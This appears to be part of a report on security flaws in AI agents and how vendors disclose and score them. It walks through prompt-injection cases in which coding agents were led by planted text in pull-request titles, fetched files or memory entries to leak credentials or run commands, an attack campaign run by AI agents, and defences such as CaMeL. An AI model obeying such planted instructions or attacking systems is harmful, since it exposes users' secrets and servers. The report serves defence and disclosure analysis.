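These three studies tested general-purpose models rather than models trained for medicine. They show that general-purpose models can be misled in medical work, which would apply to any hospital product built on such a model without further protection. Newer models have since replaced all of those tested, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products.

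### Research software on open networks: MONAI Label

In September 2026 attackers took over a university server through MONAI Label, an open-source program that research teams use to label medical images and train models on them. Amazon's threat intelligence team published an account on 20 November. The team knew the details because the attackers had left their prompts and their AI agents' output on a control server that anyone on the internet could access without a login.

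The attackers used Cairn, an open-source framework for AI agents that test systems for weaknesses. They gave the agents a list of university servers in East Asia and one goal, "obtain shell access", meaning the ability to run commands (Constantin, 2026, *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says*). Amazon has moderate confidence that the attackers were linked to China, because of the language of the prompts, the time zone and the choice of targets. It did not connect them to a known group or government.

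Most of the campaign failed. The agents spent about 16 hours and 148 steps on one university's Redis database but never gained control of the machine, although the database required no login. For another target, they collected about 80 real usernames from staff directories, laboratory websites and research papers. Help Net Security's *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (2026) reports that they then spent over six hours trying more than 30,000 combinations of usernames and passwords, without success.

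MONAI Label was much easier to attack. The agents mapped the application's functions and found that its upload function didn't properly check file names, so a stranger could write files outside the intended folder, a flaw called path traversal. They wrote files to the server about 11 minutes after mapping the application. In a later session, they used the flaw to run their own code with full administrator rights.

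In one session, a person intervened and gave the agents a route into a second university's network, which ran the same software. Amazon infers that the attackers had already broken into that network also, but has not confirmed this. Amazon did not report any theft of patient data.

The agents took only 11 minutes partly because the target was weak; they had failed elsewhere for most of a day. Path traversal is an old and well-understood mistake, and MONAI Label ran without a login by default. The flaw scored 9.8 on CVSS. The agents didn't need to manipulate a medical model, which fits Lai and Spring's view. The specialist setting may still have mattered, because MONAI Label's newest release dated from 2024 and a niche research tool attracts less scrutiny than something like OpenClaw.

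Amazon reported the flaw to the maintainers, who added a fix to the public source code on 19 October, according to Infobae's *Amazon identifica falla en un software médico, tomaron servidor en 11 minutos* (2026). They published an advisory on 18 November but didn't release the fixed version, 0.8.6, until 22 November, as Mynavi News' *AIエージェントが約11分で未知の脆弱性を発見・悪用、AWSが攻撃の実態を報告* (2026) reports. For those 34 days, anyone could have worked out the flaw from the source code, while people who installed the latest release still got a vulnerable version.

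On 23 November CISA added the flaw, now CVE-2026-133968, to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue and gave federal agencies until 26 November to fix it. The maintainers also advised users to switch on the login, keep the server off untrusted networks and run it from an account with limited rights. Anyone whose server had been exposed should also check for altered files, because the new version doesn't remove an intruder who has already broken in.

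### The disclosure rule for medical devices

US law requires more of companies that sell medical devices. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, in force since March 2023, applies to devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. A company that asks the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to sell one must submit a plan for finding and handling vulnerabilities after the sale, including procedures for coordinated vulnerability disclosure. It must also provide security updates and list the device's software components, including open-source ones.

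The duty applies only to medical devices that need the FDA's permission. It would not normally cover a research tool such as MONAI Label or an experimental medical model shared on Hugging Face. It also usually excludes a general-purpose chatbot that its maker doesn't offer for diagnosis or treatment, even if many patients use it that way. If a manufacturer builds any of these into a device that needs permission, its plan must cover that device, and the component list should help the manufacturer find out whether the device uses the faulty version of MONAI Label.

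The law doesn't mention AI models or their training data as components. Its disclosure requirement is about cybersecurity, so a company could satisfy it and still have no procedure for handling a report that its model recommends adult doses for children. Abtahi and colleagues add that regulators rarely require tests against deliberate attacks, so a manufacturer may have a good process for receiving reports of weaknesses without having tested for them itself.

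### Finance, law and driving

Fine-tuning a model for finance or law probably weakens its refusals too, since fine-tuning on maths problems does. But few studies have measured this. Chhabra and colleagues found so few standard safety tests for these fields that they made their own. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro generate 2,000 candidate requests for each field, then selected by hand 201 for law and 142 for finance. Test sets that small, from a single team, can't establish how common the problem is among commercial products.

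Planted instructions could be a greater danger in law and finance than in medicine. Few people who send a scan to a hospital want the diagnosis to be wrong, but a law firm's model reads documents written by the other side, and a bank's model reads applications from people who want a loan. Opposing parties and loan applicants have an obvious motive to influence the answer, like the job applicant in David C's example. This argument rests on incentives, and showing how well legal and financial products resist planted instructions would take tests like those of Clusmann and colleagues.

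The medical results are least informative about driving. Much of a self-driving car's software interprets data from cameras and other sensors without following written instructions, so altering the camera images is a different kind of attack. The surgical video study would be more relevant to a car that used a vision-language model, which can read text on a sign and might act on it.

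## Whether a patch can close an agent flaw

Each time Anthropic fixed its coding agent, Claude Code, Elad Meged of Novee Security found a new route to the same kind of secrets. If the number of such routes is finite, ordinary patching works but takes several rounds. Otherwise, the only lasting protection is to limit what the agent can do, as David C advises.

### Three rounds against Claude Code

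Meged attacked Claude Code's GitHub Action, which runs the agent automatically on a software project, for example to respond to bug reports from strangers. Nobody approves its individual commands, and the machine it runs on holds credentials. He tested it on Anthropic's own project with the default settings, so Anthropic could not blame a customer's configuration.

*Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) describes three successive flaws. Anthropic's harness put commands through 23 security checks, but the checks treated one option of the version-control program Git as harmless text. Git treated it as the location of a program to run, so an attacker could run any code. OpenClaw's maintainers had to patch the same kind of mismatch. Anthropic then removed the agent's general access to the shell, but the harness still automatically approved some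 file-reading commands, which Meged used to extract secrets.

The last route went through Hugging Face. Anthropic had approved the whole site for Claude Code's web tool, although anyone can publish files there. GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) explains that Hugging Face counts each fetch of certain files as a download. Planted text could make the agent fetch an attacker's files in a pattern that encoded a secret, which the attacker could then read from the public download counts. Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.163.

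Meged told Help Net Security that the fixes "weren't inadequate or lazy". He objects that bug bounties, which pay for each finding, can let a company treat every one as an isolated bug it has dealt with. He thinks that when the same researcher keeps breaking the same part of the design, the payments give a false impression that the company has removed the underlying weakness. He still thinks Anthropic was right to pay.

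The patches did reduce what an attacker could gain. The first flaw let attackers run any code, while the last, with a moderate CVSS score of 6.5, let them steal only data that Claude could read. But in the spring of 2026, researchers other than Meged were still finding new ways to attack. *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) describes a vulnerability in the same GitHub Action that could have compromised any project using its workflow, including Anthropic's own. Attackers had exploited variants of the configuration mistakes it covers before it came out on 1 June. Four days later, Microsoft (2026) published its own finding that the Action could expose credentials when it read untrusted material.

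### Redesigning the harness

Google responded to Meged's findings by changing what its coding agent, Gemini CLI, trusts. Google's advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), describes two faults. When Gemini CLI ran automatically, it trusted whatever folder it was working in and loaded settings from it, even if the folder contained a stranger's proposed changes. In a mode that approves every action, it also ignored detailed limits on which commands could run, so an operator who had permitted one harmless command had in effect permitted all of them.

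Since version 0.39.1, Gemini CLI has enforced those limits, and operators must mark a folder as trusted before an automatic run will load its settings. The change broke some customers' automation, and Google told everyone who runs the agent this way to review their setup. Operators set the same switch whether they process colleagues' code or strangers' code, but those who process strangers' code should first follow Google's advice on protecting the workflow. An operator could set the switch without following that advice and bring back much of the old exposure.

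OpenAI's flaw was in an automated workflow that ran its agent, Codex, twice in the same folder. During the first run, an attacker could get Codex to write instructions into AGENTS.md, a file of guidance for agents. The second run had more privileges and treated those instructions as trusted. OpenAI split the workflow into isolated jobs so that the two runs no longer shared a folder, but it made this change only in its own project. *Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026) reports Novee's warning that other organisations with similar workflows may still be vulnerable. They would have to make the same change themselves.

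Meged favours structural changes of this kind. He wants harnesses to check again when they use a result, because an earlier approval may no longer hold. For instance, a command that reads a password is harmful if the next step publishes its output.

Some flaws can be fixed without such a thorough redesign. The security company Wiz found that six coding assistants mishandled symbolic links, which are files that point to other files. A malicious project could contain a link with an innocent name. An agent that appeared to edit a project file would then actually write to a more sensitive file, such as the list of keys that can log in to the computer. The standard fix is for the agent to find the link's real destination before asking the user for approval. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* reports that Amazon, Cursor and Google fixed the flaw. Anthropic rejected the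 report because the user had trusted the folder and approved the edit, though current versions of Claude Code do resolve the links.

A better model would not have helped with this flaw. In Wiz's test, Claude's reasoning correctly identified the link's target as Claude's settings file, but the approval prompt mentioned only an edit to "project settings.json".

Vendors also have to agree that there is something to fix. In February 2026 the security company Mindgard told Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that once a user trusts a folder, the companies' coding agents trust every later change to it, whoever makes the change. All three closed the reports as not a bug, according to Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever*. Google's April advisory covers whether an automatic run initially trusts a folder, but doesn't mention rechecking it after its contents change.

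### Ruflo, and memory that outlasts a patch

Ruflo is an open-source harness that coordinates groups of Claude Code and Codex agents. By default, it let anyone who could reach it over the network use its tools without logging in. The Hacker News' *Ruflo MCP Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Commands and Poison AI Memory* (2026) reports that 233 tools were exposed, including one that runs shell commands, and that the flaw has the maximum CVSS score of 10.

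Noma Security (2026) found the flaw and reported it on 30 June, and the maintainer, Reuven Cohen, released a fix within 24 hours. Ruflo now by default accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, restricts the command tool and requires a login for the database of conversations. Noma confirmed that the fix worked. NIST's *CVE-2026-59726 Detail* (2026) lists every version before 3.16.3 as affected.

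For someone who installed Ruflo after that, the patch closed the flaw. But Ruflo's agents also keep a store of patterns learned from earlier work, which influences their later answers. An attacker who got in before the update could have added instructions to it. The update replaces the program but leaves the store's contents in place, so the agents could go on following the attacker's instructions after the attacker had lost access. Operators of an exposed installation therefore had several things to do besides updating:

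| What an attacker could have done | What the operator has to do |
|---|---|
| Come back through the same opening | Install version 3.16.3 or later and close ports 3001 and 27017 at the firewall |
| Copied the access keys for paid models | Replace all of them |
| Planted instructions in the agents' memory | Search the store for entries that don't belong there |
| Tampered with stored conversations | Check the MongoDB database that holds them |
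| Left a back door in the container | Rebuild it from a clean copy |

Most of these steps are also taken after ordinary break-ins, and the victims of the LiteLLM attack had to replace their credentials too. Searching the memory is harder because a planted instruction may look just like something the agent learned from a legitimate task.

Attackers can also reach an agent's memory without breaking into the server. Cisco researchers demonstrated this on Claude Code with a method called MemoryTrap, which Anthropic has since blocked. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), Cisco's Idan Habler explains that one poisoned entry can spread to other users' conversations or to other agents that share the memory. He recommends recording where each entry came from and giving it an expiry date. After an intrusion, an operator could then delete everything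 from a doubtful source without judging each entry by its wording.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, has a tool that screens what an agent writes to its memory and reads from it. The tool also saves copies of the memory, so an operator can restore one from before an attack. Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* (2026) reports that the tool caught 37 of 40 attacks in the project's own test and raised no false alarms on 15 harmless entries. Fifteen entries are too few to estimate the false alarm rate well, since a tool that wrongly flagged one entry in ten would still clear all 15 about a fifth of the time. The project has not yet tested the tool against attacks written by someone who knows its published rules. Restoring an old copy works only if the operator knows roughly when the attack began.

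### Keeping strangers' text away from the plan

A harness can be designed so that planted text has little influence even if a model believes it. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich describe such a system, called CaMeL. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested in the notes of their last meeting. CaMeL handles the request in stages:

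1. One model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program: find the notes, extract the document's name and Bob's address, fetch the document and send it.
2. A second model reads the notes and extracts the name and address. It has no tools, so an instruction hidden in the notes can't make it send or delete anything.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and records where each piece of data came from and who may see it.
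4. Before each action, that software applies a security policy. If the address came from notes that a stranger could edit, for instance, the policy can block the email or ask the user.

Text in the notes can't add a step to the program, because the model that wrote the program never read the notes. The text can still supply a false address, so CaMeL also needs the records and the policy. The guarantee depends on a sound policy and on code that enforces it correctly. It doesn't ensure that what the agent reads is true, so a false claim planted in an email can still end up in a summary.

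The researchers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in settings such as email, banking and travel booking. It completed 77% of the tasks with its guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. It also used nearly three times as much text, making it more expensive to run. Someone also has to write the policies, and users may stop reading approval requests if they get too many.

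The loss of seven percentage points is modest, but it may be larger for the agents that Meged attacked. Someone delivering a document can plan the steps in advance, but a coding agent investigating a stranger's bug report has to read the report before it knows which files to open or which tests to run. A planning model that can't read the report can't plan much of the work, but letting it read the report removes its separation from untrusted text. CaMeL's record of where data came from would still help, because the harness could use it to refuse any web request that depended on a password. That would block the route through the download counts even if nobody had anticipated it.

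### What a success rate means over many attempts

Most agents still rely partly on the model to ignore planted instructions, and developers measure how often it fails. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it published results from a test by the security company Gray Swan that used only strong attacks. A single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time. That rate is a poor guide to current products because newer models have replaced Opus 4.5. Anthropic also reported results for repeated attempts.

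If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 4.7%, the formula can be compared with Anthropic's measurements:

| Attempts | Chance of success if attempts are independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63.0% |

The formula overstates the danger here because the attempts weren't independent. Some tasks are probably much harder to attack than others, so an attacker who has failed 50 times is likely facing a hard one, and the next 50 attempts are less likely to succeed than the first 50. Even so, a model that resisted 95% of single attempts failed in most cases when the attacker had a hundred attempts.

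A real attacker's attempts may not be independent either, which can also help the attacker. Someone who can see how an agent responds can improve the text after each attempt and reuse successful wording against other people who use the same agent. A defender may notice repeated failures and block the sender, but this is difficult on a public project where anyone can open a new account.

If attempts are independent, an attack with a 1% success rate has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 tries. To keep that chance below 1% over 1,000 tries, the success rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000. Lowering the rate helps, but at these levels the harm still depends heavily on what the harness lets the model do after a successful attack.

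### What would settle the question

Meged's three rounds don't show how much work it took to find each new route. To find out, a vendor could pay the same outside team to attack its agent after every fix, and publish how many hours the team needed each time. If the hours rose steeply with each round, patching would be gradually closing the flaw. If a new route took about a week every time, Meged would be right that the fixes were only moving the flaw.

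The same team could attack a redesigned harness, such as Google's, with full knowledge of how it works. A test of a system like CaMeL would have to use real bug reports and real email, and count both the tasks that users gave up on and the secrets that leaked. To test Ruflo's remedy, testers would need to plant instructions in an agent's memory, ask operators to follow the published steps, and check whether the agent still acts on the planted instructions a month later.

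## When a flaw gets a public identifier and an advisory

A patch protects only the customers who install it, and most of them learn from an identifier or an advisory that they need it. In 2025 and 2026, vendors changed several agents in response to reported attacks without publishing either. They usually said the product was working as designed. The makers of Ray and MCP said the same of their products, with different results.

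### Three agents that gave away credentials

In October 2025 Aonan Guan told Anthropic that strangers could steal credentials through Claude Code Security Review, a tool that checks proposed changes to a GitHub project. According to Guan's account, reproduced in ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), the tool copied the title of each proposed change directly into the model's prompt. The agent could run any command, and those commands could read the project's credentials. An instruction planted in the title made the agent look up the credentials and publish them in its report as a security finding.

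Anthropic asked whether the attack could also reach GitHub tokens, which can give access to the project itself, and it could. In November the company raised the CVSS score from 9.3 to 9.4 and paid Guan $100, according to The Next Web. It also blocked one command the attack had used. In the tool's revised documentation, Anthropic warns that the tool "is not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and should review only trusted changes. It recommends a GitHub setting that holds back outsiders' changes until a maintainer approves the run.

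Guan and his colleagues then tried the method on two more agents. Google's Gemini CLI Action posted its own access key in a public comment, and Google paid $1,337. GitHub's Copilot Agent was harder to attack because the software around the model hid credentials from the agent's commands, scanned the agent's work for them before publishing it, and blocked most network addresses. But other programs on the same machine still held the credentials, the scanner didn't detect them in a different encoding, and the agent had to be able to send its work to GitHub, where the attacker could read it.

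GitHub first closed the report as a known issue that it could not reproduce. Guan replied with the list of credentials that Copilot's filter was supposed to hide, which showed that GitHub had meant to prevent this leak. GitHub reopened the report and paid $500 in March 2026. Guan published his findings on 15 April.

Many projects were never exposed. When an outsider proposes a change from their own copy of a project, GitHub by default withholds credentials from the runs that the change starts, so the attack on Anthropic's tool worked only on projects that had relaxed this rule. The Copilot attack worked only if a project member assigned the attacker's request to the agent, though the member couldn't see the instructions hidden in it.

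There was also no complete fix to announce. Guan told SecurityWeek, in its article *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, that Google had added warnings to the model's instructions but left the agent with the same tools, and that Anthropic had blocked one command although others could do the same job. Guan had not tried a full bypass of Anthropic's new version. An advisory claiming that an update had solved the problem would have misled customers. But an advisory can also recommend precautions, as CERT/CC's notice about MS-Agent did, and it reaches people who installed the tool months ago and have no reason to reread the documentation.

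The missing advisory probably mattered most to careful users. Anthropic's setup example makes GitHub fetch the review tool's newest code at every run, so projects that copied the example automatically got the change that blocked the command. Security specialists often recommend keeping such tools at one known version instead, which protects a project if someone publishes a malicious update, as TeamPCP did with LiteLLM. Projects that followed this advice kept the old code, which still allowed the command.

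Even when a vendor publishes an identifier, the identifier may be attached to a product that customers don't recognise. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* describes a fault in the part of Claude Code that limits which internet addresses the agent can contact. If a user permitted no addresses, the software permitted all of them. Anthropic fixed the fault on 26 November 2025, but its identifier, CVE-2025-66479, names only a library called sandbox-runtime. Guan objects that most Claude Code users don't know they have this library.

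On 3 April 2026 Guan reported another way to bypass the same restriction. Anthropic replied that its staff had already found the flaw and released a fix on 31 March. It closed the report as a duplicate and issued no identifier. Who finds a flaw first determines who gets paid, but the flaw affects customers still running the old version regardless of who found it.

### Ray's disputed number

Ray, which Cursor used to train Composer 2, spreads computing work across many machines. Its job interface runs the programs it receives, and the affected versions did not check who had sent them. The security company Bishop Fox found this flaw in August 2023, and attackers were exploiting it by September, according to Wiz's *CVE-2023-48022*.

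In November, Ray's maker, Anyscale, disclosed five vulnerabilities and fixed four, according to TechTarget. It disputed the fifth, the missing login, calling it "an expected behavior and a product feature" in a statement quoted by VentureBeat. Ray is designed to run its users' programs and, according to its documentation, should be kept on a strictly controlled network. The flaw still received a CVE identifier and a CVSS score of 9.8. Its entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, *CVE-2023-48022 Detail*, is marked "Disputed" and includes Anyscale's objection.

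Oligo Security found that most scanners that check code for known vulnerabilities did not report the entry because it was labeled as disputed, so many development teams never heard of it. In early 2024, Oligo reported that attackers had compromised thousands of Ray servers that were open to the internet. Anyscale said at the time that it had received no reports of exploitation. The two statements can both be true, since a company may not notice that attackers are using its server to mine cryptocurrency, and has little reason to tell Anyscale if it does.

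In a later campaign, ShadowRay 2.0, attackers joined hijacked Ray clusters into a network that mined cryptocurrency and spread itself to other exposed clusters, according to BeyondMachines. Positive Technologies' *Anyscale · Anyscale Ray · CVE-2023-48022* reports over 230,000 exposed Ray servers, though not all of them are necessarily compromised. Anyscale offers a tool that checks whether a server is open to the internet. Since version 2.52.0, Ray can also require a login token, but customers have to turn this on.

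Anyscale was right that nobody should put Ray on the open internet, but many people did, despite a warning in the documentation. The flaw's identifier didn't help much either, because the dispute kept it out of the scanners that would have alerted them.

### How MCP starts a tool

An agent can use MCP tools on its own machine as well as on remote servers. For a local tool, the settings contain a command that starts the tool's program. In April 2026 the security company OX Security reported that Anthropic's original MCP code would run whatever command the settings contained. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* explains that if the command did not start an MCP tool, the user got an error message, but only after the command had run.

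This does little harm while users choose their own tools, but it becomes dangerous when someone else can write the command. OX found the problem in GPT Researcher, a server application that let its users enter such a command and gain control of the server. In the code editor Windsurf, a malicious website could plant text telling the agent to add a command to the settings. TechTalks' *Anthropic's MCP vulnerability* (2026) reports that Windsurf made the change and ran the command without asking the programmer.

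Anthropic, Microsoft and LangChain, which makes a popular package for building agents, told OX that this behaviour was by design. They want MCP to remain a universal standard that doesn't restrict what developers can run. Anthropic said the report did not describe a valid vulnerability because "it requires explicit user permission for the file change". It later revised its security policy to advise caution with local tools and to make developers responsible for using them safely.

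The security company ARMO also rejected OX's description. According to Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE*, ARMO argues that starting a local MCP tool is no more dangerous than installing a software package, which can also run code, and that developers should vet both in the same way. Patch Day Alert considers this technically sound but beside the point, because a designer whose defaults lead many developers into the same mistake is partly responsible for it.

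According to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, OX proposed that MCP itself prevent the mistake by running only commands declared in a manifest and blocking high-risk programs by default. Developers who build a command from changing input would have to turn on a mode labelled dangerous, and marketplaces would require manifests signed by verified developers. Anthropic declined to change the protocol.

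Anthropic's reason doesn't cover all the cases. Windsurf never asked for permission, and on a shared server the "user" who supplies the command may be an attacker. Those are faults in particular products, and they did receive identifiers. OX says its work led to ten identifiers for flaws rated critical or high, including CVE-2026-30615 for Windsurf. Similarly, a server that opens strangers' pickle files gets an identifier, but the pickle format doesn't get one for its ability to run code.

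When each product gets its own identifier, each needs a separate report and fix, as with the ShadowMQ vulnerabilities. A safer default in the official code would protect developers who had never heard of the problem, though it would somewhat inconvenience those who need the flexibility. The figures in OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* mostly measure MCP's popularity. OX also ran commands on six live services, which is better evidence of the danger. The company sells a product that looks for these settings.

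It is unclear who would now have to agree to a change. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic gave MCP to a Linux Foundation body in December 2025, four months before the dispute became public. More vulnerabilities are turning up in software built on MCP. In November 2026 the security company Alt Security said that vendors had fixed the five it had made public, but that many of the dozens it had reported privately still had no fix (Matthews, 2026, *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*). A safer way of starting local tools would prevent only some kinds of flaw in such software.

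### Who may assign a number

The CVE catalogue has no separate rules for AI. When version 4.0 of its rules came out in 2024, *Expected Impact of the CNA Rules 4.0*, an episode of the programme's podcast, We Speak CVE, described the assignment of identifiers as technology neutral and gave AI as one example. A flaw in a product that contains a model can therefore still qualify. The current version, the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), took effect on 25 August 2026. In late 2025, a working group was drafting guidance on prompt injection that would help people apply these general rules to AI.

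The rules give the body responsible for a product, often the vendor, the first chance to assign a number or decline, but the vendor has no veto. The CVE Program's *CVE CNA Workshop Meeting Notes 2024* (2024) record a participant's comment that if a vendor declines, someone else will write the entry, and the vendor can then dispute it. This happened with Ray, whose number came from MITRE, as OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) shows.

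A vendor's refusal still matters. Authorities of last resort, which handle products that no other body covers, may have to decide on incomplete technical information. Daniel Larson of CISA told the CVE Program's July forum that these authorities depend on vendors to validate reports, and that overloaded vendors may be slow to do so. If the vendor replies that its agent is working as intended, an outsider needs a strong case to overrule it.

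AI companies are starting to assign CVE numbers themselves. In August 2026 Cybersecurity Dive reported that the CVE Program had made OpenAI and Anthropic temporary numbering authorities. The aim is to handle the many vulnerabilities their models find, mostly in other people's software. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets the conditions for a six-month trial. A participant may not number a flaw in a product if the vendor is itself a numbering authority. If the vendor isn't one, the participant must notify it and can publish an entry after 72 hours if nobody else has.

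Participants must not assign an identifier if strangers can reach the flaw only in an installation that the vendor doesn't support. Ray's documentation rules out use on an open network, so this condition would have kept its flaw from getting an identifier, even though attackers compromised thousands of servers. The same reasoning could exclude Guan's first case, because Anthropic's documentation now says that the review tool is only for trusted changes. The condition spares maintainers from reports about setups that nobody uses, but it also lets a vendor avoid an identifier by adding a warning to its documentation. It would work better if it depended on how many people run the product in the unsupported way.

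### Services that only the vendor can fix

Flaws in hosted services often get no CVE identifier because customers have nothing to install, as happened with Google's Dialogflow CX. However, the CVE rules allow identifiers for these flaws and include a label for vulnerabilities that exist only in fully hosted services. Microsoft gave EchoLeak an identifier, for example.

Customers may still have work to do after a vendor fixes a hosted service, such as replacing leaked credentials. Guan advises Copilot users to check whether anyone has assigned the agent a request containing hidden instructions, which they can't do if they never learn of the attack.

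A public identifier is also less useful for a hosted service, because customers have no installed version for a scanner to check. A dated notice that describes the exposure and lists what customers should check would provide most of the benefit, even without an identifier.

### Scoring an attack that works some of the time

Guan published the score of his first case, 9.4, without the answers that produced it. CVSS version 3.1 asks eight questions, and these answers fit the attack and give that score:

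| Component | What it asks | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | How close must the attacker get? | Network: anywhere on the internet |
| Attack complexity | Does success depend on conditions outside the attacker's control? | Low: no |
| Privileges required | What access must the attacker already have? | None: anyone can propose a change |
| User interaction | Must somebody else do something? | None: the review starts automatically |
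| Scope | Does the damage reach systems under separate control? | Unchanged |
| Confidentiality | How much can the attacker read? | High: the project's credentials |
| Integrity | How much can the attacker alter? | High: a token may allow changes to the project |
| Availability | How much can the attacker disrupt? | Low |

The formula turns the first four answers into a figure for how easy the attack is, here about 3.9, and the three answers on damage into a second figure, about 5.5. They add up to 9.4 after rounding. Some answers are debatable. The scope answer changes how the formula combines the two figures, and another scorer could answer "changed" because a stolen token opens GitHub, which is arguably a separate system. That would raise the total. If somebody has to assign the request to the agent, as with Copilot, the ease figure drops to 2.8 and the score to 8.3.

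Attack complexity is the hardest question to answer when the flaw is in a model, because the same planted instruction doesn't work every time. If the scorer rates complexity as "high" for that reason, the score falls from 9.4 to 7.7, and the severity from critical to high. The only other answer is "low", so an attack that works half the time can get the same score as one that works once in a thousand tries. CVSS 4.0 has a separate question that covers attacks that may have to be launched several times, but it also has only two answers.

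"Low" seems right for Guan's case, because an attacker can easily propose another change on GitHub. It would be less suitable for an attack on an agent that reads one document a month. The success rate can also change when a vendor replaces the model, which would make the published score out of date even if the faulty code in the harness stays the same.

A score can also fail to reflect how customers use a component. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025) gives the sandbox library's fault a CVSS 4.0 score of 1.8 (low). That is reasonable if the fault only helps code already running inside the sandbox. In Claude Code, however, planted text can cause such code to run, and the user had switched off network access to stop it from sending data out.

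OWASP has proposed a scoring system for AI that combines the ordinary CVSS score with a score for the agent's characteristics. A 2025 draft rates ten of these from 0 to 1, including autonomy, access to tools, memory and unpredictable behaviour. It averages their sum with the CVSS score, then adjusts the result for whether attackers are already using the flaw. Unpredictable behaviour raises this score, although it can lower a CVSS score. But averaging can make a critical flaw look less serious because it is in a moderately autonomous agent. For example, a flaw with a CVSS score of 9.4 in an agent that scores 5 out of 10 gets 7.2 before the adjustment.

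Microsoft's severity guide for AI systems, which uses no formula, rates planted instructions by what the attacker gains and whether the victim has to do anything. An attack that takes another user's data is critical if that user doesn't have to do anything, and one level lower if they have to click. These criteria are easier to apply consistently than a success rate, but they don't help a security team choose between two critical flaws when one works far more often. Microsoft wrote the guide for reports about its own products, so other vendors may rank the same attack differently.

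### Counting the users left behind

Guan's main claim, that users stay exposed when vendors keep quiet, can be tested directly. Files in public GitHub projects show which version of a tool each project uses and what triggers it. Researchers could count the projects that still run an old version of Anthropic's review tool, with access to credentials, on changes submitted by strangers. They could then compare how quickly projects updated that tool with how quickly they updated Gemini CLI after Google published its advisory in April 2026. Much faster updates to Gemini CLI would suggest that advisories work, although Google's update also broke some customers' automation, which would have drawn attention to it even without an advisory. If hardly any projects were exposed, the vendors' silence would have done little harm.

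A scan of the internet could record the version of each exposed Ray server and whether its owner has switched on the login. If most owners of recent versions have left it off, an optional login and a warning in the documentation are not enough. Settling the MCP dispute would require a change to the code. MCP's maintainers could adopt one of OX's proposals in the official package for one programming language. After a year, researchers could check whether products built on that package had fewer of these vulnerabilities than the rest.

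## Testing by outsiders: bug bounties, contests and legal protection

Guan, Meged and most others who found the flaws described so far don't work for the companies whose products they tested. Some hoped for a bounty, and many work for security firms that gain customers from well-publicised findings. Others enter contests. Each arrangement has rules about what testers may attack and what counts as a success, and these rules largely determine which flaws people look for.

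### What the companies pay for

A tester can seek a bug bounty at any time by finding a flaw in a listed product and sending the company instructions for reproducing it. Under the policy Anthropic published on 7 May 2026, reports must include a working demonstration. Anthropic pays only the first person to report a flaw, and it gives one award for several vulnerabilities with the same cause.

The main programmes for AI products differ in what they accept:

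| Programme | What it covers | Highest payment | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Vulnerabilities in its code and infrastructure | No maximum in the policy | Jailbreaks, harmful answers, invented answers |
| Google, AI products | Attacks that change a victim's account or data, leak private information or copy a model's parameters | $30,000 with bonuses | Problems with the content of answers |
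| OpenAI, security | Security vulnerabilities | $100,000 | Prompts and answers with no verifiable effect on security |
| OpenAI, safety | Hijacked agents, abuse of MCP connections, leaks of internal reasoning | $7,500 | Jailbreaks, and hijackings that work less than half the time |
| Microsoft, Copilot | Security vulnerabilities in Copilot products | $30,000 | Prompt injection that affects only the attacker |

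Google's terms date from October 2025, when SecurityWeek described their scope. They allow payments of up to $20,000, plus bonuses for a report's quality and novelty, according to the rules quoted in VPNHub's *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program*. Microsoft's Copilot bounties ranged from $250 to $30,000 in early 2025, according to Techzine's *Microsoft increases bug bounty rewards for Copilot security vulnerabilities*. OpenAI's two limits come from DIGIT and SecurityWeek.

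In March OpenAI (2026) opened its safety programme for reports that don't meet its criteria for a security vulnerability. Of the five programmes, only this one lists hijacked agents as a separate category, but it pays much less than the security programme. OpenAI also runs a private bounty for universal jailbreaks, which work across many questions. In July OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak that gets past its biological weapons safeguards. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* likewise handles universal jailbreaks separately from faults in code.

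### Agent flaws that earn nothing

In early 2026 researchers told several companies that attackers could get their agents to fetch hostile material and follow instructions in it. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) reprints the replies. Cursor refused a bounty because its programme excludes prompt injections that ask the agent to run untrusted instructions. OpenAI said both its programmes exclude the content of prompts and responses unless it has a directly verifiable effect on the security of a listed service. OpenClaw closed the report because it treats a skill as trusted once the user has installed it. It counts prompt injection as a vulnerability only if the injection also gets past a separate barrier, such as a login, an approval rule or the sandbox.

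Asking testers to show a consequence is reasonable, because otherwise anyone could collect a bounty for demonstrating the already known fact that a language model sometimes follows planted text. But the consequence often depends on how a customer has connected the agent, and testers normally can't attack a customer's installation to prove it.

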